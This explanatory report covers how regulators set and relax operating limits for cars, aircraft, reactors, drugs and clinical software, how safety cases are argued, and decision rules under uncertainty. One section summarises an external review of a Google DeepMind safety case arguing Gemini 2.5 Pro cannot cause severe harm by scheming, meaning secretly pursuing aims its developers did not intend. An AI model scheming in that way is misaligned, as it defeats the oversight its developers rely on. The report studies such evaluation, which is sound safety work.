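In a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the Swiss expert called the increase to 130 km/h counterproductive because Switzerland was still revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit. Experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either. The final text allows higher speeds only for vehicles with better sensors and the ability to change lanes, but it does not require a manufacturer to complete any particular distance at 60 km/h first.

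Later changes have made the conditions more specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records a supplement that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. A further proposal covers cars that work in several countries. Manufacturers would have to explain how they identified each country's traffic rules and what tests they carried out for that country, and the approving authority would consult the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the responsible working party adopted this proposal in September 2026 and submitted it for a vote in March 2027.

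### Limits that widen with experience

Aviation regulators have tied limits more closely to service records. From 1953, US rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. If one engine failed, the other had to last until landing, and the piston engines of the time failed often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, so the US Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under rules for extended-range operations known as ETOPS. It approved some versions of the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes in 2011.

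The permitted diversion time depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight across the world fleet. The last column of the table shows the diversion time multiplied by the highest permitted shutdown rate.

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the remaining engine also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
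| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

The longest diversion has nearly tripled, but the chance of losing the second engine during it has not risen, because the engines had to become more reliable first. Once an aircraft type has been in service for a while, the regulator can check the engine shutdown rate against actual flights.

The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but a shared cause can stop both. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked all its fuel over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores. ETOPS rules therefore cover much more than the engines themselves. They limit when the same mechanic may do the same work on both engines, and they require the fire suppression in the cargo hold to last 15 minutes longer than the diversion.

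Regulators sometimes approve a use before there is a service record. In 1995, before the Boeing 777 had carried paying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, based on its design and an unusually demanding test programme. The agency could still shorten the diversion time if the engines performed worse in service than expected.

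New kinds of nuclear reactor have much less of a track record. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that publishes nuclear safety standards, has drafted advice on them. Its *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* recommends setting operating limits conservatively to allow for what engineers still do not know. For example, a component might run at a lower temperature than its designers think it can withstand. Under the draft, these limits may need to stay in place until operating experience fully justifies the reliability figures in the safety assessment.

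Where uncertainties remain, assessors should also consider extra tests or a longer commissioning phase, when operators test a plant before normal operation. The first unit of a new design could have additional maintenance, inspections and condition monitoring to give engineers a baseline for how the equipment behaves in a real plant. The operator may stop the extra checks once the data meet the agreed criteria or show no harmful trend. Later plants of a similar design may need a smaller test programme.

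The guide also applies this caution to familiar equipment in a new place. Existing plants remove hydrogen with devices called passive autocatalytic recombiners. If a new design puts one permanently in a strong radiation field, the radiation could slowly weaken it. The guide recommends additional radiation tests and says operators might have to replace the device periodically.

Unlike the ETOPS rules, the draft gives no figure for how much experience is enough. A common threshold would be hard to set, because airlines accumulate millions of engine-hours while a new reactor design may have only one or two units for years. The decision to relax the limits therefore depends on judgement, at a time when the operator has a plant to pay for and good reason to want them relaxed. A regulator can reduce this pressure by agreeing the criteria before the plant starts up.

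The guide is not yet final. The IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States* gave governments until 1 August 2025 to respond. In early 2026 an IAEA list showed staff still working through the comments, which is step 9 of a process that reaches publication at step 14. The IAEA does not appear to have published a final version since.

### Limits that users can ignore

A medicine's approved indication states the disease, and often the group of patients, for which the regulator has accepted the evidence. The label also gives the dose and lists who should not take the drug. These limits resemble an operational design domain, but nothing in the medicine enforces them. In the United States and many other countries, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a different disease, age group or dose. The law mainly restricts the company, which generally may not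 promote such uses.

Off-label use is common. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) estimated that it made up 21% of US prescriptions for widely used drugs in 2001. About three-quarters of the off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

Some off-label prescribing is good medicine. Companies have often not run trials in children or in people with rare cancers, so a doctor who kept strictly to the label would have little to offer them. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that adverse effects were 44% more frequent when doctors prescribed off-label. The excess came from off-label uses without strong evidence. Where the evidence was strong, the rate was close to that for approved uses. Patients who receive drugs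 off-label may differ in other ways from those who do not, so the study cannot prove that the prescribing caused the harm. It does suggest that off-label prescribing is most dangerous where the evidence is weak, but doctors cannot learn from the label which off-label uses have weak evidence.

### Conditions the system cannot detect

Unlike a pill, a car can prevent its own use outside its approved conditions, but only if it detects that it is outside them. It can use a digital map to determine that it is on a motorway, but the map may not show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago. Cameras and other sensors do not always make up for this, and Waymo taxis have entered closed freeway lanes.

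Grip is another difficult condition. If a wet road allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 217 metres to stop from 130 km/h. A car with a sensing range of 150 metres would have to slow to about 100 km/h. Regulation 157 requires cars to adapt their speed in this way, but a car cannot directly measure the grip of a road surface it has not reached. It has to infer the grip from the temperature, the rain or small slips of its own wheels, and a patch of ice on a bridge may give no such sign.

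Sensors can also lose range without an obvious fault. If a sensor has detected nothing far away since the car started, the road may be empty or the sensor may be dirty. Regulation 157 suggests that the system should rely on the declared range only after detecting at least one object that far away since the car started.

When the car cannot measure the condition that matters, the developer can base the limit on something the car can measure. A manufacturer worried about ice might keep the system off whenever the air is near freezing. This is safer, but it rules out many cold, dry days when the system would have worked well.

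### Limits that remove the benefit

Enough such restrictions can leave a system safe but rarely available. The original limit of 60 km/h, on roads built for twice that speed, confined automated lane keeping to traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz, which received German approval under those rules in 2021, offered its system for heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. Suppose such a system halves the accident rate while it is on, but drivers can use it for only 2% of their driving. It would then prevent about 1% of their accidents, assuming that this 2% is as dangerous as the rest.

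A system with narrow limits also reaches them more often. A car that can drive itself only in a traffic jam must hand control back to the driver whenever the jam clears, and each handover brings some risk. The developer also learns less, because a long record in slow traffic is weak evidence about driving at 130 km/h.

Restricting how an aircraft can be used moves some of the risk elsewhere, because people still make the journey. Under the 60-minute rule, airlines crossed oceans with three- or four-engine aircraft or sent twin-engine ones on longer routes closer to land. To judge whether a limit improves safety, a regulator has to compare the forbidden use with what people will do instead.

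### Hospitals that differ from the test site

Hospitals can use software that predicts illness outside its tested conditions without anyone noticing, because a new hospital looks much like the ones where the software was tested. The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. The model calculated a score from a patient's record to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

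*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. In comparisons between a patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own figures were between 76% and 83%.

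At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified, just 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

Differences between hospitals explain only part of the gap. Epic had also defined sepsis partly by what doctors recorded for billing, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Even if that is right, hospitals could not predict how well the model would work for them from Epic's published figures without testing it locally.

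The mix of patients a hospital treats can also change. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The software had not changed, but many more of the patients had a serious new infection.

Epic issued a revised model in 2022, so these results describe an older product. According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic advised hospitals to train the revised model on their own patients' data before use. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, published in 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on the Michigan hospital's records. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a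 blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill came from records of what doctors had already begun to do. A hospital that tests such a model on its own patients therefore also has to test it at the point in their care when a warning would still be useful.

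## Arguing safety from stated assumptions

Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model depended on how the company defined sepsis and on when in a patient's stay the model made its predictions. A hospital that did not know this could easily expect too much of the software. Developers can set out such assumptions in a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and context.

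The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed after their own disasters. In these industries, the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits new technologies, which don't have detailed rules yet, but it depends heavily on the quality of the operator's argument.

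### How a safety case is built

The argument starts with a top-level claim about the whole system, such as "this pump is adequately safe for routine use". No single test can establish a claim that broad, so the people making the argument break it into narrower sub-claims until they reach ones that evidence can support directly. They also record the context by specifying which pump, which users, and what counts as adequately safe.

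In a set of templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define an assumption as a claim asserted without justification. They also use "side claims" to explain why the evidence at each step is enough to support the claim above it. If a laboratory has tested 50 pumps, for example, the side claim might be that those 50 are representative of the pumps on sale.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the evidence at the bottom. The most widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation, calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". Another notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, is named after its three parts.

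A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report of a pump that delivered an overdose. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, although the claim may still be true. For instance, if all 50 test pumps were new, the results are weak evidence about worn ones. Better evidence can often resolve an undercutting defeater, but a sound rebutting defeater usually means changing the pump or the claim.

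### An insulin pump on a hospital ward

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the upper part of a safety case for an insulin pump. Suppose the pump is for adults on a hospital ward, where nurses follow the user's guide. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for that use, meaning that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British test, the manufacturer must take any precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

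Hawkins starts with three hazards: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. There is one sub-claim for each, that the manufacturer has reduced the risk far enough. With invented figures, the argument about low blood sugar might run as follows:

1. Tests show that the pump cannot exceed a certain rate, even when its software fails.
2. At that rate, a patient's blood sugar takes at least 90 minutes to fall to a dangerous level.
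3. Nurses measure blood sugar every 60 minutes.
4. A nurse who finds a falling level therefore has at least 30 minutes to stop the pump and treat the patient.

In Hawkins's method, the authors look for defeaters at each level of the argument before they go on to the next. Hawkins finds five for the pump:

- The pump as built may differ from the design document. The authors add evidence about who wrote and checked the document.
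- A user might modify the pump. Tests show that it is tamper-proof, which answers the objection.
- Staff may not follow the user's guide. The hospital has to supply training records and audits, some of which will exist only once the pump is in use.
- The list of hazards may be incomplete. The authors defend the process that produced the list, and the hospital sets up a way to report new hazards.
- Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions. The authors add this hazard to the list and a fourth sub-claim to the argument.

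### Moving the pump to patients' homes

Now suppose the manufacturer wants to sell the same pump for home use. Every test result is still true, but several of the arguments no longer work.

| Part of the case | Support on the ward | What changes at home |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | Rate-limit tests, hourly checks by nurses | Keep the tests; replace the hourly checks |
| High blood sugar | Tests of the blockage alarm, nurses within earshot | Keep the tests; show that someone will hear the alarm and know what to do |
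| Infection | Sterility tests, nurses who change the tubing | Keep the tests; show that patients can change the tubing safely |
| Allergic reaction | Tests of the materials, allergy records | Keep the tests; find another way to check for allergies |
| Complete list of hazards | Review by engineers and nurses | Redo it, to include children, baths and power cuts |
| Correct use | Staff training and ward audits | Redo it entirely |
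| Pump matches its design | Factory inspections | Nothing |

The argument about low blood sugar fails at its third step. A patient who sleeps for eight hours takes no blood sugar readings in that time, so a fault could do serious harm long before anyone noticed. The 90-minute figure also needs checking, because people at home exercise more and eat at less regular times than patients on a ward.

Hawkins recommends starting with the parts that a change affects directly and then working out which other claims depended on them. The operator may have to restrict or stop use in the meantime. This method works only if the manufacturer wrote down that the nurses' checks mattered. If it had reported only 10,000 ward treatments without an overdose, nobody could tell how much of that record was due to the pump and how much to the nurses.

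### Constrained and envelope claims

The manufacturer could repair the case for home use by adding a glucose sensor that stops the pump when blood sugar falls. The claim would then be of a different kind. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January, sort the claims in AI safety cases into several types:

| Type of claim | What the developer asserts | Example |
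|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for a purpose | Safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces |
| Marginal | It is at least as safe as something else | No worse than the previous version |
| Constrained | It is safe within stated limits | Safe with text from internal sources, when authorised employees use it |
| Envelope-constrained | It is safe within tested limits, and moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them | Stops, reduces its functions or hands over to a person |
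| Capability-limited | It is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing | Cannot connect to the internet |

The safety claim for the original pump is constrained, so it depends on someone enforcing the limits. In the office example, a login can keep out unauthorised people, but an employee may still paste in text from an outside email.

An envelope claim needs more support, because the developer has to show that the system is safe inside its limits, detects when it leaves them, and reaches a safe state in time. The UN rules for automated lane keeping require evidence of all three. The developer also has to justify the choice of safe state. Stopping the pump protects a patient from low blood sugar, but a patient who goes without insulin for long enough will develop high blood sugar, which is another hazard on the list.

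Good detection can greatly reduce the danger of use outside the limits. Suppose again that 1% of use is outside them and causes accidents at 100 times the normal rate, which doubles the overall accident rate. If the system detects 90% of that use and always stops safely, the overall rate is

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.1 × 100) = 1.09

times the rate inside the limits. But designers can build in detection only for the departures they have thought of. Epic's sepsis model went on issuing alerts when the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

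Marginal claims are attractive when nobody can say how safe is safe enough, but they can hide a gradual decline in safety. If a developer accepts each new version that is no more than 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth update could be 63% more dangerous than the original. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often compared a system with a baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. Envelope claims require monitoring in use, but at most 10% of the studies linked claims to such monitoring.

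### Safety cases for advanced AI

A general-purpose AI model has no defined setting of use comparable to a hospital ward. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of such a model without defined operating conditions, and proposes operational design domains for AI. Much of the work on safety cases for the most advanced models instead relies on claims that a model's capabilities are limited, for instance that it cannot give significant help with a cyberattack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

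Habli and colleagues consider such claims essential but incomplete, because harm also depends on the people and equipment around the model. Their "BIG" argument is meant to be balanced (it weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it joins the technical and social evidence) and grounded in established safety engineering. It has four linked parts:

- An ethics argument explains which trade-offs the developer has made and why the people affected could accept them.
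- A system argument covers the hazards of the whole product or service, including human oversight and backup systems.
- An argument for each purpose-built model covers its training data, its tests and its safety requirements.
- An argument for any general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

One example is software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify a clinical hazard, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers then penalise the model for that recommendation during training. The clinical claim and the technical one depend on each other, so a change to either means checking both.

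In principle, the developer of a general-purpose model could write the fourth part once, and each business using the model would write the rest for its own context. Businesses would still need to know what the developer had assumed, and many do not have that information.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the timing of AI safety cases. They find that most published work argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. An AI developer could likewise record how it chose training data to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues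 acknowledge that some of the work they criticise briefly mentions these earlier stages.

An aerospace engineer can calculate the effect of a stronger fan blade before anyone builds it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. Tests of the finished model will therefore have to count for more than they do in aviation. The earlier decisions still matter, because developers cannot tell from test results alone why a model passed or whether its successor will.

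### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

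Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. Together they then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and listed defeaters. They also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify using the model.

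The reviewers could not tell which decision the case was meant to support. DeepMind cited the case in the model's published description, which suggests that it played a role in the release, but later called this part of its safety policy exploratory. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, so some of their criticism is too severe if DeepMind intended it only as research.

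The scope was also unclear. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if its aims were wrong, but most of the text was only about harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They also questioned a premise of the case, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage was an accident, so it is better evidence against the broad top claim than against a claim about scheming. Their other main example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in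 2012, falls below their own threshold.

The context was "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not establish whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that might surround it. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable conditions for when it would expire. During those months, the company would be working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacked, because they also make a model more useful.

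The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results were if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without a dangerous ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 50% of the time because the tests are too narrow. A failure is then 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. An assessor who was 50% confident before the tests that the model lacked the ability would be only 66% confident after a failure.

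Barrett and colleagues gave no figures of their own, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks tested but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

The reviewers noticed many of these problems on first reading. If they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing definitions. Bloomfield helped develop the method the team used, so the review is not an independent test of it.

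### The Nimrod disaster and confirmation bias

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. This makes the writers prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturers had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

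The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But part of that record came from years when the aircraft were newer and the air force used them less heavily than it did by the early 2000s.

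In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod's safety case were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help write the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling" because their authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe.

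The review nevertheless concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases". According to his December 2009 statement, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. However, according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

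The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson doubts that better practice would be enough. In a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that reviewers of a safety case share its authors' confirmation bias, and that unless something counters this bias, detailed rules based on past experience work better. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Detailed rules are a good alternative for familiar equipment, but regulators have little experience on which to base them for a new technology.

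One reply is to ask independent reviewers to show that a system is not safe to deploy, as Leveson herself has suggested. Barrett and colleagues took this approach with Gemini. Hawkins also wants authors to challenge their own argument while the design can still change, and to record each defeater and how they answered it. Such a record helps only if someone acts on it. The Nimrod case left many risks open and was signed off anyway. A regulator therefore needs the power to refuse a case that still has serious open defeaters.

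Authors can also state how confident they are and lower the figure for each remaining doubt, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues propose. Suppose ward trials would justify 95% confidence in the pump if nurses always made their hourly checks, and the assessor is 90% sure they do. The assessor can take the worst case, as in conservative Bayesian inference, and assume zero confidence in the pump if nurses miss checks. Overall confidence is then 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

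Small doubts add up in a large case. If the top claim depends on 20 sub-claims, each with 99% confidence, the total doubt could be as high as 20%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rules for such calculations as a research topic, and often assessors can only judge whether a doubt is still significant. A precise figure may also make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

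There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI but acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

Supporters of safety cases often point to North Sea oil, where an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that the recurring major accidents there have ceased since safety cases became compulsory. This is weak evidence, because equipment, management and regulation can all change over the same period. Luck may also explain part of the record, since an industry that averages one major accident every ten years has about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one.

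Leveson has used the same industry to argue the opposite. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". That comparison is no more conclusive, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that people could ask for the same proof of every other safety activity. Major accidents are too rare to provide that proof quickly. Researchers could learn more in a few years by comparing similar projects with and without safety cases and counting the serious hazards that engineers found in time to change the design.

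## Deciding how much uncertainty to accept

An assessor who is 86% confident that an insulin pump is safe still has to decide whether hospitals may use it. The evidence alone cannot settle this, because people who agree on the evidence can disagree about how much risk to take. Regulators therefore need a decision rule. The main ones are a fixed limit on risk, a duty to take reasonable precautions, a comparison with what people already use, a calculation of expected benefit, and the precautionary principle. When evidence is limited, the choice of rule can determine the decision.

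### Fixed limits and reasonable precautions

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines the first two rules. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides the risk of death into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
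| From those limits down to 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for members of the public, because others impose the risk on them. HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000, for example, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000.

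A fixed limit stops a regulator from exposing a few people to extreme danger for the benefit of everyone else. But the regulator needs an estimate of the risk to compare with the limit, and estimates can differ widely when evidence is thin. If a driverless car has covered 27.5 million miles without a death, its observed death rate is zero, which would pass any limit. By RAND's formula, however, testers cannot yet rule out a rate ten times that of human drivers. HSE notes that fixed limits often push regulators towards worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality.

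Averages can also hide danger to particular people. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the lowest band. HSE still acted, because some landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants at much higher risk.

In the middle band, operators have to weigh the cost of each further precaution against its benefit, as in the insulin pump's safety case. According to HSE's guidance, the leading court case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

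This calculation also depends on knowing the risk. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is worth £1 per person per year, and removing a one-in-a-thousand risk is worth £1,000. An assessor who does not know which risk applies cannot say whether a £50 precaution is excessive or clearly necessary.

For familiar hazards, HSE mostly avoids the problem by requiring established good practice, but a new technology may not have any. In that case, HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

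### No worse than what exists

People already accept the risk from human drivers, so it seems reasonable to accept a driverless car that is no more dangerous. Engineers call this standard "positive risk balance". Applying it requires good risk estimates for both the new technology and the old one.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's own figures cover 271 million driverless miles, over which the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according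 to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. But a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more deaths over that distance about 47% of the time, so the count is almost no evidence either way. Waymo has since driven close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. The engineer Phil Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around two billion miles.

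Nobody has shown whether Waymo's death rate is higher than that of human drivers, so a safety judgment based on deaths depends on who bears the burden of proof.

It is also unclear which human drivers to compare against. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing new, well-equipped taxis on good roads against an average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. By the start of 2026, Waymo had done most of its driving on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

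### Expected benefit and the value of a pilot

Another approach is to multiply the benefit or harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 10% chance of costing 500. Nobody knows which, but one year of use will show it. Over ten years, full release without any possibility of withdrawal has an expected value of

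0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400 lives saved

If the regulator can withdraw the technology after a bad first year, the expected value is

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 850

A third option is a one-year pilot at 5% of full scale, followed by full release if the technology turns out to be good:

0.05 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500) + 0.9 × 900 = 812

The table also shows the results if the chance of harm is 20%.

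| Policy | Lives saved, 10% chance of harm | Lives saved, 20% chance of harm | Worst first-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, no withdrawal | 400 | −200 | 500 |
| Full release, withdrawal possible | 850 | 700 | 500 |
| 5% pilot, then decide | 812 | 719 | 25 |

At a 10% chance of harm, the pilot saves 38 fewer lives in expectation than a full release that the regulator can withdraw, because most people wait a year for something that is probably good. But it cuts the worst first-year loss from 500 lives to 25. If the chance of harm exceeds one in six, the pilot also saves more lives in expectation.

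The pilot helps most when the regulator could not withdraw a full release. In that case, it is expected to save 412 more lives than the best decision without a pilot, and this difference is the value of the information it provides. Some releases are permanent, such as publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

The example assumes that a small pilot reveals the answer as quickly as full release. If the pilot takes two years instead of one, its expected value falls to 724 at a 10% chance of harm and 638 at 20%, and full release with withdrawal is better in both cases. If learning depends only on the amount of use, a 5% pilot would need 20 years to produce as much evidence as one year of full release. However, at a 10% chance of harm, even a five-year pilot is better than a permanent release.

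Some harms also appear only at scale. Zipper describes how many Waymo taxis stopped and jammed major intersections when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. A pilot with a dozen cars could have shown that they stop in a power cut, but not what happens when hundreds stop at once.

The probabilities in such a calculation are often little more than guesses, but some conclusions do not depend on them much. In this example, the pilot gains 905 lives if the technology is good and loses 25 if it is not, so it has a higher expected value than refusal unless the chance of harm is above 97%.

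### The case against waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, apply similar reasoning to driverless cars. In this RAND study they compare releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that they modelled 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. Early release saved more lives in most of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. Two of the futures show why:

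| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars go on sale 20 years before the delayed cars and improve as they drive. By 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers, and the delayed cars are still five years from going on sale. The early cars are therefore only slightly safer than human drivers for a short time, when few people own one.

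The main weakness of this argument is that the regulator has to know the cars are 10% safer. Showing such a small difference from deaths alone would take about 32 billion miles of driving, with about 310 deaths, according to the margin-of-error formula in RAND's earlier study. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. The model therefore shows when to release a car known to be slightly safer, but regulators usually have to decide about a car that might be less safe.

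A bad crash could also set the technology back. Groves told Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, that if the public is not ready for deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years", as long as the delay in RAND's second future. Experience so far is less alarming. After a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, General Motors closed the company, but Waymo kept expanding. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had not influenced the study.

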